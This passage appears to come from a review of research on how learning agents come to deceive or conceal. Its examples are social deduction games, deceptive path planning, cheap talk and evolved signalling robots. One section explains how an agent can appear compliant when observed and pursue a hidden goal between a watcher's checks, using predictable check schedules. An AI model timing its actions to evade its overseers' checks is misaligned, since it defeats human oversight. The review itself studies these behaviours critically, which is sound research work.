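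The explanation fits the runs in which red received the bonus better than those in which it didn't, because red learned to pretend only when it received the bonus. Green might have had a motive to pass as blue whatever red did, since a blue soldier that can't tell green from red may shoot both. Green's movements may also have become less distinctive for some reason unrelated to blue's beliefs. The experimenters could have tested this by stopping blue from shooting green and checking whether green's movements became distinctive again.

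*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the method as high in internal validity but with "near-zero ecological validity", because it requires discrete visible actions, identifiable roles and observers that reason about role probabilities. The criticism is fair for uses of the formula outside games, but the last requirement is less strict than it sounds, because blue's networks never applied Bayes' rule explicitly and the formula still provided a useful training signal. The criticism also doesn't affect the finding that red failed to deceive without the bonus.

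### A later test gives a different result

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents earned a bonus for predicting what others believed, rather than for changing those beliefs in a particular direction. Preliminary results suggested that this could help with both coordination and deception.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) removes the bonus altogether. Its method, D-BOS, trains a critic to estimate how much reward an agent can expect given what each observer seems to believe about its role. It then uses Bayes' rule to project those beliefs a few steps ahead and adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to beliefs with a high estimated reward. This pushes the agent to reveal or conceal its role, depending on which would help it win more often.

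The table compares D-BOS with the −log ρ bonus and with a standard learning algorithm that used only the game's reward. It shows how often the deceiving side won, with standard errors. The D-BOS rows use the agent's own view as a stand-in for what observers think it can see.

| Training method | Red in Rescue the General | Spy in Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 |
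| With the −log ρ bonus | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 |
| D-BOS, looking one step ahead | 18.5% ± 7.3 | 36.3% ± 11.0 |
| D-BOS, looking three steps ahead | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 42.3% ± 8.8 |
| D-BOS, looking five steps ahead | 6.6% ± 1.6 | 41.3% ± 3.9 |

In these tests the bonus made red less successful, whereas Aitchison and colleagues found a modest benefit. Sane and colleagues argue that an agent that tries to hide its role at every step becomes unnaturally cautious, which observers then learn to recognise. They also call the bonus short-sighted, which is only partly right. The formula scores each action separately, but the learning algorithm maximises the sum of future bonuses, so red can learn to accept some exposure now for more concealment later. A more basic problem is that red can earn the bonus in games it loses.

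The evidence against the bonus is also weak. In Avalon, each method had three runs. The spy trained with the bonus won 44, 15 and 14 per cent of games, while the one trained on game reward alone won 34, 29 and 40 per cent, so one bonus run beat all three ordinary ones. In Rescue the General, the gap between the two methods is only slightly larger than its standard error. The test opponents also differed, as Aitchison and colleagues mixed opponents from all eight of their runs, while Sane and colleagues used opponents trained alongside the agent.

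The D-BOS results may help explain why red didn't deceive in the original experiment. D-BOS has the same incentive to deceive as an ordinary learner, because both are rewarded only by the game, but it explicitly works out how its actions affect beliefs. In Rescue the General, D-BOS won about twice as often as the ordinary learner when it looked three steps ahead, as one would expect if useful deception exists in the game but is hard to find. However, the large standard error makes the comparison unreliable, and a higher win rate doesn't prove that red misled anyone. All the methods also performed worse late in training as blue came to dominate.

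The most successful version in Avalon estimated separately what each observer thought the spy could see. It looked one step ahead and won 55.7 per cent of games, compared with 36.3 per cent for the version that used the spy's own view for everyone. A spy has to avoid suspicion from the Resistance while coordinating with its fellow spy, so treating all observers alike loses useful information. Looking too far ahead lets errors in these estimates build up, which Sane and colleagues give as the reason the five-step version did so badly in Rescue the General, where beliefs are harder to estimate from what agents see on the map.

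### Hidden Agenda, where a witnessed attack leads to a vote

In Rescue the General, a player that recognises a red player can shoot it but can't warn anyone. Aitchison and colleagues left the game's optional voting system off because agents never learned to use it well. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) built voting into the rules of a game inspired by Among Us, which *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later adapted for language models.

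Hidden Agenda has four crewmates and one impostor on a map of 40 by 31 squares. The crewmates collect fuel from rooms near the corners and bring it to the centre. The impostor knows everyone's role and can fire a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game. Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or by voting the impostor out. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active.

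Each player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, which extends nine squares ahead, five to either side and one behind. The window covers about a tenth of the map. The beam reaches two squares, so an impostor two squares behind a crewmate is within range but outside the crewmate's view.

If an active crewmate outside the beam's range witnesses an attack, a vote begins immediately. Otherwise, one begins every 200 time steps. The players move to a separate room and have 25 time steps to vote, see how others are voting and change their votes. Anyone who receives at least half of the active players' final votes goes to jail for the rest of the game.

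The risk of an attack therefore depends on how likely someone is to see it. Suppose, leaving aside routine votes, that a vote after a witnessed attack removes the impostor half the time. The game ends when the impostor freezes a third crewmate, so it only has to avoid removal after the first two attacks. If somebody sees every attack, the probability of this is 0.5², or 25 per cent. If somebody sees only one attack in five, the risk of removal after each attack is 10 per cent, and the probability of surviving both rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent.

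Players get 4 points for a win and lose 4 for a defeat. Crewmates also get small rewards for picking up and delivering fuel, and the impostor gets 1 point for every crewmate it freezes. Players get no reward for staying unseen, so any tendency to avoid witnesses has to come from its effect on these other rewards.

### Three ways for training to end

Kopparapu and colleagues trained the five agents together in ten runs from different seeds, for a billion time steps each. The runs settled into three patterns:

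- in five runs, the impostor usually won by freezing crewmates;
- in three runs, the crewmates usually won by voting out the impostor;
- in two runs, the crewmates usually won by delivering the fuel.

The paper calls these patterns equilibria in the sense that learning tends to fall into them and stay there, not in the game-theoretic sense. Once one side starts winning quickly, the other gets too little useful feedback to find a counter-strategy. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports a related difficulty with language models, whose play did not reliably improve when training rewarded only the outcome of each game.

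Ten runs are too few to establish how common each pattern is. Impostors won five of them, but their true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The designers also chose the game's settings after searching, with one run per setting, for those that produced the most varied strategies, so the spread of outcomes partly reflects that choice.

During training only, these agents' critic received every player's role and distance from the agent, and an additional task taught the agent's memory to predict the other players' roles. When Kopparapu and colleagues trained a standard agent without these additions, all ten runs ended with the impostor dominating. They introduced both additions together, so it isn't clear which one caused the difference, but the comparison shows that crewmates with the same field of view could learn very different defences.

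In the runs that crewmates eventually won, they became better at predicting who the impostor was early in training. By the end, predictions were about equally good in all three patterns, which the paper attributes to impostors getting better at their role. A crewmate's ability to use what it sees may therefore matter most early on, before the impostor has gained a lasting advantage.

### Isolated targets, partners and votes

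In some runs, the impostor learned to freeze only crewmates that were alone. No active crewmate then sees the attack, and the victim can't accuse the impostor because frozen players can't vote. This is the clearest example in either study of an agent exploiting another's limited field of view without a reward for doing so.

Attacking isolated crewmates is concealment, though, and not necessarily deception. The other crewmates don't learn who attacked, but nothing has led them to suspect the wrong player. Kopparapu and colleagues also don't report how often the impostor passed up targets with other crewmates nearby, so it may attack lone crewmates simply because they are easier to approach. An experimenter could test this by letting the impostor attack in front of others without triggering a vote. If it still preferred isolated targets, avoiding witnesses would not explain the preference.

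The obvious defence is to stay with a partner, which Among Us players recommend because a partner can report an attack. In the runs that crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to work in two pairs, and members of a pair often cast the same final vote. This evidence comes from ten games with trained agents. The analysis picked out the two closest crewmates and displayed them as a pair, so their closeness is partly a product of the method. The similar votes are more informative, but partners could vote alike without agreeing to, because two crewmates that stay together see much the same events. The experimenters didn't measure whether crewmates in pairs suffered fewer attacks.

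Even when an attack leads to a vote, the group may blame the wrong player. In one game the paper describes, the orange impostor followed the pink crewmate and tried to freeze it but missed. The votes split mainly between orange and pink, and the group eventually jailed pink. The impostor then followed the green crewmate and missed again. Green voted for orange at almost every step of the next vote. Orange first voted for green, then switched to blue, which was wasting votes on the already jailed pink. Purple finally joined green in voting for orange, and the crewmates won.

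The first vote removed an innocent player, which helped the impostor, and the impostor's later votes against crewmates look like attempts to shift the blame. But this is an interpretation of one game after the fact. The crewmates may have chosen pink because they couldn't tell which of two nearby players had fired, in which case the impostor was lucky rather than deceptive. Comparing how crewmates vote when they can and can't see the impostor's votes would show whether those votes influenced them.

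The strategies also might not work against unfamiliar players, because each agent in Hidden Agenda always played the same role with the same four partners. Crewmates could recognise one another's habits, and the impostor could learn to copy them. Carminati and colleagues show that such private conventions can matter greatly in theory, because a majority that agreed on a password unknown to the informed minority could identify all its members immediately. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has since included Hidden Agenda in a public collection of environments that tests agents with unfamiliar players, so researchers can now check for these conventions.

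### Neither study varied the field of view

Red's sight range stayed at six tiles throughout the Rescue the General experiment, and every player in Hidden Agenda kept the same field of view. So neither study shows whether a narrower view would have produced more deception or a wider one would have stopped it.

Rescue the General already allows a controlled experiment, because researchers can set each team's range of sight separately and choose to reveal everyone's role. Red's score alone would be a poor measure of the result, because a wider view would also help blue find the general and other blue soldiers.

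Hidden Agenda would require more care because its voting rule depends on what players see. A wider window would let crewmates witness more attacks and so trigger more votes, even if they learned nothing more about who was responsible. To separate these effects, the experimenter could widen the crewmates' view without changing the area in which an attack triggers a vote.

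## Hiding a goal from a watcher who sees only some of the time

An agent with a secret goal still has to travel towards it, so anyone watching can infer something about the goal from the route. Researchers call the watcher's task goal recognition and the agent's task deceptive path planning. In most of their experiments, the watcher sees every move, or every move up to some point, and only the goal is hidden. In a few, the watcher also misses some moves, which allows a different kind of deception.

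### How a path gives away its destination

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid and moves one square at a time. Its goal is either the top left or the top right corner, and a watcher initially considers both equally likely. Each corner is six steps away. A step up brings the agent closer to both corners, so the watcher learns nothing from it. A step left brings the agent closer to the left corner, but an agent bound for the right corner would waste two steps by taking it, because it would have to step back.

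To turn this into probabilities, the watcher has to assume something about how agents behave. The usual assumption is that they take nearly the shortest route, so long detours are unlikely. With a penalty of one point per step and no discounting, the observer model in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* comes to

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−extra steps),

where the extra steps are those the path has already wasted if that is the goal. This is Bayes' rule, with the exponential standing in for the chance that an agent with that goal would take that path. After one step left, the right corner has a probability of e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.12.

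The table compares three routes to the right corner when the watcher sees only the first three steps.

| Route | First three steps | Total length | Watcher's probability for the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Right, right, up | 6 | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous | Up, up, up | 6 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated | Left, up, up | 8 | 0.12 |

*Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes ambiguity and exaggeration as the two most studied types of deception in this field. An ambiguous route hides the goal by not favoring any possible goal for as long as possible, while an exaggerated route heads toward a decoy to give the watcher a false belief about the goal. Ambiguity adds no steps here because the routes to both corners share the path up the middle, but exaggeration adds two.

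How much either route helps the agent depends on when the watcher must act. On the ambiguous route, the true goal's probability jumps to 0.88 at the fifth step, when the agent turns right along the top row. The exaggerated route misleads the watcher for five steps, and the probabilities are equal again after the sixth.

How well exaggeration works also depends on how much inefficiency the watcher expects. If the watcher tolerates detours more, counting each extra step half as much, the exaggerated route lowers the true goal's probability only to 0.27. The direct route also reveals less, with the true goal's probability at 0.88. A watcher who knows that agents often exaggerate should stop assuming short routes altogether, just as the defender in the feint game stops relying on the first step.

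### Physical deception in the particle world

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced physical deception, a well-known early task for learning agents. Several "good" agents move around a flat simulated world with an equal number of landmarks. They know which landmark is the target and earn more the closer any one of them is to it. An adversary also wants to reach the target but must infer which landmark it is from the good agents' movements. *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a reward that also penalizes the good agents based on the adversary's distance from the target.

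Only one good agent needs to be at the target, so the others can stand at the other landmarks. Once every landmark has an agent, their positions no longer indicate the target, and an adversary choosing between two landmarks can only guess. A single agent couldn't create this ambiguity, because its final position would reveal the target.

Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, used an adversary that always went to whichever landmark had a good agent closest to it. When the good agents were trained only to keep the adversary away from the target, they didn't learn any reasonable behaviour. The researchers therefore trained them to cover all the landmarks first, then gradually introduced the reward for keeping the adversary away. The agent assigned to the target learned to stand slightly back from it, so that another landmark had a good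 agent closer to it.

With two good agents, raising the weight of this reward from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the average number of times the adversary selected the target from 19.8 to 11.6. It also reduced the time the agents spent covering the landmarks closely, from 38.5 steps to 14.4. At a weight of 0.5, training failed again.

Standing back is a form of exaggeration, and it works because the adversary follows a fixed rule. A learning adversary could come to recognise the target as the landmark whose guard keeps its distance. Ghiya and Sycara also tried a learning adversary but reported results only for the fixed one.

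### Penalising movements that reveal the goal

An agent can also learn to hide its goal without ever meeting a watcher. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice to maximise

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state).

The last term is mutual information, which measures how much someone who can see Alice's position learns about her goal from her next action. If Alice has two equally likely goals and always turns left for one and right for the other, her action reveals one bit, which is the maximum. If she goes up for both, it reveals nothing. A negative β penalises her for revealing information, and a positive β rewards her for it.

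This penalty favours ambiguity over exaggeration. If Alice always began by walking away from her goal, her first step would still reveal one bit of information about it. The step would fool a watcher used to honest agents, but one that knew her habit could reverse the signal to infer her goal.

The first test used a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the top corners. With a negative β, Alice learned to go up as far as she could before turning, which added no steps. Strouse and colleagues then froze her policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who saw her position and action at every step but had to infer the goal. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it. With β at zero, his time was between the two but closer to the revealing case.

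In a second game, Alice and Bob each needed a key to open the right door, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice could pick up a key that fitted only one door, which gave away her goal, or hide her goal by taking a longer route to a master key. Without the penalty, she always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every game. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. A Bob trained against the Alices from those runs beat or tied with them much less than half the time.

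So the penalty sometimes prepared Alice well for a competitor she had never met. Strouse and colleagues didn't train her against Bob with a reward for winning, so the results don't show whether she would have found the longer route on her own.

### Watchers that learn from earlier journeys

Bob could learn how Alice behaved but Alice couldn't respond, whereas both sides adapt in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*. The maps are 49 or 100 squares on each side and contain five possible goals. The observer is a recurrent network pretrained on shortest routes. On each of 400 journeys, it sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and predicts the goal. It then receives the full route and the true goal and updates itself, while the planner receives the observer's prediction.

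The planner's reward includes a bonus proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the observer assigned to the true goal. With a maximum bonus of 100, the planner earns 10 when P is 0.9 and 80 when P is 0.2. Another term rewards making the observer's probabilities more equal. With five goals, the two terms conflict once P falls below 0.2, because the bonus still rewards exaggeration while the other term rewards ambiguity.

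A planner with a largely fixed ambiguous route did well at first because the observer had previously seen only shortest routes. The observer soon learned the pattern, and the deception stopped working. Updating the planner after each journey was not enough, since it was always responding to the observer as it had been one journey earlier. The paper's method also adjusts for how the observer is likely to change. It kept the true goal's probability lowest throughout the 400 journeys, though its routes were slightly longer.

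In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for the goal the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught the agent more often with every method, but the increase was slowest with the new one.

### A robber and a police control room

Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, studied a robber leaving a city by one of several exits. The police see the robber's position at every step but don't know which exit it has chosen. At each step they send one unit of reinforcements to an exit. The robber wants as few units as possible at its exit when it arrives. A detour can draw units to other exits, but it also gives the police time to send more.

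Both sides learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action. The robber received a large bonus for reaching its exit, with penalties for taking longer and for police units recently sent there. The police received a reward for sending units to the exit the robber had just moved towards, with further rules for ties. This reward did not depend on which exit was the robber's goal, so it trained the police to trust the robber's apparent direction. Their network received only the robber's current position, the exits, any obstacles and the units already sent, so it had no record of the robber's path.

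The main measure was the share of police units that went to fake exits. The table gives this share for the trained police against three robbers.

| Setting | Takes the shortest path | Visits a decoy first | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 28.6% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Two exits, obstacles | 32.0% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Several exits | 57.1% | 66.0% | 44.4% |
| Several exits, obstacles | 57.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
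| Changing exits | 53.1% | 64.0% | 40.3% |
| Changing exits, obstacles | 52.8% | 60.2% | 72.3% |

The learned robber misdirected the police more than the honest shortest-path robber in only two of the six settings. Both settings had obstacles, which the shortest-path robber had not learned to avoid, so its figures are a poor baseline there. Simply visiting a decoy first misdirected more units than the learned policy in five settings.

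Wasting a larger share of the police units doesn't necessarily mean a better escape, though. If the robber takes 7 steps and the police waste 28.6 per cent of their units, the robber meets 5 units at its exit. If it takes 14 steps and the police waste half, it meets 7. The learned robber may therefore have been right not to make long detours, but Mareddy and Maity don't report the unit counts that would settle this.

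The figures are also noisy. Police who choose between two exits at random should waste about half their units whatever the robber does, but the reported shares range from 28 to 64 per cent. Differences of a few points between robbers therefore mean little.

Mareddy and Maity also trained agents without the specially designed rewards, and the wasted share rose from 28.6 to 46.6 per cent. The police were misled more without these rewards, so the rewards seem to have helped the police more than the robber. Mareddy and Maity nevertheless conclude that the rewards are essential for effective deception.

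### A watcher that sees position but not velocity

In *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025), the watcher is a red agent that can always see the position of its target, a blue agent, but not the target's velocity or the random disturbances that affect it. The blue agent tries to keep its velocity close to a planned value while using little effort.

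Blue can add movements that are useless for its main task. It models red as comparing the hypothesis that blue is making no such movements with the hypothesis that blue is making them in a particular pattern. The log-likelihood ratio measures which hypothesis fits better, and it is positive when the pattern does. Blue receives a reward for raising this ratio, and a weight λ sets how much the reward counts relative to the main task. Zhou and colleagues estimated the results from 10,000 simulated paths for each value of λ.

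| Weight on misdirection, λ | Cost of the main task | Average log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −96.98 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78.14 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −69.55 |

The cost quadruples from the first row to the last, rising faster as the ratio improves. The first 9.7 points of improvement add 0.11 to the cost, and the last 8.6 add 0.54. Even at the highest weight, the average ratio remains far below zero, so the test would still favour the hypothesis that blue is adding nothing.

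Blue's extra movements make the position data a less reliable guide to its real task, which is closer to concealment than to deception. It is unclear what false belief blue is trying to create, because if red correctly concluded that blue was adding the pattern, that belief would be true. The likelihood ratio also depends on blue's velocity, which the real red agent can't see, so the table describes an imagined watcher with more information than red has.

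Zhou and colleagues then let red respond through informants who can reveal blue's pattern and subtly change it. Red would like to eliminate the pattern, but that would make blue suspicious, so large changes carry a penalty. In one simulation, two rounds of changes brought blue's cost and the log-likelihood ratio close to their values without misdirection. This defence relies on inside information that a watcher with only a partial view wouldn't have.

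### When the reward itself asks for deception

In three of these experiments, the designers put hiding or misleading directly into the agent's objective. Alice loses reward for informative actions, the planner in the repeated journeys earns more when the observer is wrong, and blue gains from distorting a statistical test. Aitchison and colleagues did the same when they gave red soldiers a bonus for hiding their role. These results aren't evidence that agents would learn the same behaviour from a task reward alone.

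Physical deception and the police–robber game reward an outcome instead. The good agents do better if the adversary stays away from the target, and the robber does better if the police go elsewhere, whatever their opponents believe. Ghiya and Sycara call their term a "deception reward", but it depends only on where the adversary goes. Their agent's habit of standing back is therefore misleading behaviour learned because it worked, though against an opponent that couldn't adapt. The robber is a weaker example because its learned policy often misdirected the police no more than an honest route did.

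Ghiya and Sycara's failed first attempt also suggests that such behaviour can be hard to discover even when it would help the agents. Their agents learned to mislead the adversary only after the designers had taught them to spread out, which already hid the target.

### Acting between a watcher's checks

When a watcher loses sight of an agent, it becomes less certain where the agent is, whatever the agent does. In *R2PS* (2025), a study of pursuit games, pursuers can detect an evader only within a limited range. While the evader is out of range, they keep a list of the places it could have reached. At each step they add the neighbours of every place on the list and remove any they can see are empty. On an open grid where the evader can stay put or move in four directions, the number of possible squares rises from 1 to 5 after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three.

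The evader can benefit from this without deceiving anyone, but it can gain more if the pursuers misjudge how it moves. By default, the pursuers in R2PS treat every possible next position as equally likely. After three steps on the open grid, they would give a probability of only 1/125 to the square where an evader that kept going straight would be.

Gaps also let an agent behave as expected whenever the watcher looks and pursue another goal in between. Suppose a watcher of the five-by-five grid sees the agent at its starting square and next sees it six steps later at the top centre. The shortest route between those squares takes four steps, so the agent could have stepped into a neighbouring column on either side and come back. The watcher can tell that two steps are unaccounted for, but not where the agent went.

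An agent that is watched constantly can hide its goal only by making moves that also fit another goal, and such moves often lengthen its route. When observation has gaps, everything the watcher sees may be accurate, but the watcher can still form a false belief by assuming that the agent behaved the same way while unobserved. A detour meant to mislead the watcher is wasted if it falls entirely within a gap.

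An agent can hide a goal more easily when it can predict the checks. Suppose it needs three consecutive unobserved steps to complete a hidden task. If the watcher looks at exactly every fourth step, the agent can always complete the task unseen. If the watcher instead looks at each step with a probability of one quarter, it checks just as often on average, but the agent gets through three steps unseen only 42 per cent of the time. With random checks, a task worth 1 when it succeeds is worthwhile only if the penalty for getting caught is less than about 0.73.

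Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of behaviour with a robotic boat and a drone whose supervisor checked on them irregularly. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, they reported that the vehicles could pursue a private objective while appearing compliant when observed. The researchers built the aim of appearing compliant into the training.

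To test whether an agent without that aim would learn to time its actions to the gaps, an experimenter could keep the number of checks the same and vary only how predictable they are. If the agent's actions toward its hidden goal fall mainly between checks when the schedule is regular but not when it is random, the agent has learned to use the gaps. If they fall between checks no more often than expected at random under both schedules, the watcher has missed them by chance.

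## Signals between agents that see different things

Messages are most useful between agents that see different things, because each can supply information the other lacks. For example, a watcher that misses some of an agent's moves could ask the agent what it did. But a receiver with a limited view often can't check the answer, so the sender can also give a false one.

### What a message can add

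*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides on game theory, gives a simple example of the benefit. Several villagers each decide whether to hunt. If everyone hunts, each gains 1, and otherwise the hunt fails. Hunting also has a personal cost, equally likely to be anything from 0 to slightly more than 1, which only that villager knows. Without messages, nobody hunts, because each villager knows that another might have a high cost and stay at home. Only those with costs well below 1 would take that risk, which makes hunting riskier still, and the reasoning repeats until no one goes. If the villagers first announce "yes" or "no", they can hunt whenever everyone says yes. With three villagers and costs of up to 1.1, this happens 75 per cent of the time.

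No villager gains by lying in this game, but a sender might if its interests differ from the receiver's. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents a sender's advantage as the part of the state that the receiver can't observe. This is exactly the part that a sender can usefully report if it is honest, or misreport if it isn't.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no resources and doesn't commit the sender to anything. They ask whether honest cheap talk can sustain itself, while reinforcement learning researchers, as Garrido-Merchán points out, usually ask whether training will produce a useful signaling code at all.

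### How much a costless message can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk becomes vaguer as interests diverge. Suppose some food is equally likely to be at any point in a ten-metre corridor. A scout can see the food, but a gatherer can't and has to choose where to stop. The gatherer's penalty is the square of its distance from the food. The scout would like the gatherer to stop one metre beyond the food, so the scout's penalty is the square of the gatherer's distance from that point.

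The scout can't credibly report exact positions. If the gatherer believed its reports, a scout that saw food at 4 metres would say 5. A gatherer that expected this would subtract 1 metre, and the scout would then add 2.

The scout can still have reason to tell the truth if its message is coarser. Suppose it says "near" if the food is in the first 3 metres and "far" otherwise, and the gatherer goes to the middle of that stretch, at 1.5 or 6.5 metres. If the food is at 2.9 metres, the scout would like the gatherer to go to 3.9. "Near" sends the gatherer to a point 2.4 metres from there and "far" to one 2.6 metres away, so the scout tells the truth. If the food is at 3.1 metres, the distances are reversed, and the scout again does better by telling the truth, which is now "far".

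Dean works out that each stretch must be longer than the one before by four times the bias, which is the distance between the two agents' preferred stopping points. The corridor therefore has room for only a few stretches. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias.

| Scout's bias | Different messages possible | Gatherer's typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
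| 0.2 m | 5 | 0.81 m |
| 0.5 m | 3 | 1.26 m |
| 1 m | 2 | 1.76 m |
| 2 m | 2 | 2.47 m |
| 2.5 m or more | 1 | 2.89 m |

With only one message, the gatherer learns nothing and goes to the middle of the corridor. This outcome, which game theorists call babbling, is an equilibrium at any bias. If the gatherer ignores every message, the scout has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages are random, the gatherer is right to ignore them.

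In the informative equilibria, the scout's messages are vague but true. The gatherer learns which stretch contains the food but not its exact position. Cheap talk between players who understand each other therefore produces less outright deception than their conflict of interest might suggest.

### What learning agents do with a biased message

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated Sobel and Crawford's game with two reinforcement learners. The pair converged to equilibrium, which agents that learn by trial and error may not always do. The sender's messages conveyed less information as its bias increased.

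Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, got a different result with a learning sender and a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally. They proved that the sender's policy can't settle on any of the equilibria unless the bias is very small. In simulations with biases equivalent to 1 and 2 metres in the corridor, the messages kept cycling. Scouts that saw food at 3 metres learned to use the word that had meant 4, the gatherer adjusted its interpretation, and scouts that saw food at 4 metres switched to another word. Only the far end of the corridor kept a stable, shared word.

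These shifting messages conveyed more than the best equilibrium does, and both players earned more. The sender kept trying to exaggerate, but the receiver corrected for it immediately and was hardly misled. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver would do worse if it adapted more slowly. It would still interpret each word by its old meaning, as agents in self-play may do while they adapt to each other.

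Learning also makes messages less reliable when interests coincide. A learning sender sometimes tries messages at random, so the receiver treats each one with some caution. The sender may then exaggerate to compensate. Even so, Calvano and colleagues showed that, in the baseline settings with no bias, any stable outcome achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit from communication.

### Robots that signalled away from the food

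The best-known experiments on false signals used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in a three-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light visible everywhere, but a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close to one. A robot gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which the others could see and which used no resources.

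Each robot had a small neural network whose 30 connection strengths came from an artificial genome and stayed fixed throughout its life. After each generation, the experimenters recombined and mutated the genomes of the best fifth to make the next generation. They ran 100 colonies for 500 generations, 20 times in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robots in a colony were identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best colonies.

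| Robots in a colony | Selection favoured | Where robots tended to signal | Performance compared with colonies without blue lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Worse |

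In the first condition, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to signal near food and the other 8 near poison. Signalling near food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, but no population switched in the last 200 generations. A single robot that changed its signal would have misdirected the others.

In the last condition, a robot at the food did better if others stayed away, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they pushed one another aside. The robots in all 20 populations tended to light up far from the food, but in 17 populations they were still attracted to blue light.

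Floreano and colleagues suggest that the light first became informative by accident. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, more blue light came from there and the light was worth following. Once robots followed it, a robot could draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. Consistent with this, the attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations.

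No part of the score rewarded misleading others, so the result is good evidence that deception can arise because it helps an agent score higher. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which adjusts one policy from its own experience instead of selecting among a thousand policies.

### Robots that stopped giving the food away

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made the robots flash blue light at random half the time. Because the robots gathered near the food, the light was still concentrated there, and the robots evolved to approach the light. Their response averaged 0.2 on a scale from −1 (repulsion) to 1 (attraction).

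The experimenters then let the flashing evolve too. The light became steadily more informative until generation 16. After that, the robots increasingly kept their lights off near the food, and the information the light carried fell sharply. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. The average attraction to blue light was still about 0.06.

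Concealment became less valuable as it spread, so the robots never hid the food completely. When blue light is a poor guide to the food, few robots follow it, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts little competition. Mutations that switch the light back on then do the robot almost no harm. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced lighting near the food by a third, but the light was just as informative as before because more robots were feeding there.

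A robot conceals food by going dark near it, and deceives other robots by lighting up elsewhere to draw them away. The two experiments were so similar that their robots may have done some of both. In the 2007 experiment, colonies with lights did worse than colonies whose lights were disabled. Robots with disabled lights cannot signal at all, so colonies with lights should have done no worse if their evolved signals had only withheld information. Their worse performance therefore suggests that the signals misled them. In the 2009 experiment, robots still approached the light on average, so it was probably a weak guide to the food, and concealment fits the result better.

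### A buyer who bluffs and a seller who stops believing

An action can also serve as a message, as when a house buyer pretends not to be interested. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and how far away each fruit was, but not how much the buyer likes each one. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer must buy one of the two. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

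The agents differ in their theory of mind, or how far they reason about each other's reasoning. The simplest buyer ignores the seller, and the simplest seller assumes it faces such a buyer. The buyer one level up plans around that seller's inferences, and the seller one level up expects the buyer to do this.

In a simplified version, everyone always picks the best option. The buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. An honest buyer walks to the orange, which shows the seller that the buyer values oranges at 9 or more. A bluffing buyer walks to the apple instead and scores 1 point less than an honest one in the first stage.

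| Buyer and seller | Price of the orange | Buyer's total | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer, trusting seller | 9.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Bluffing buyer, trusting seller | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Bluffing buyer, sceptical seller | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

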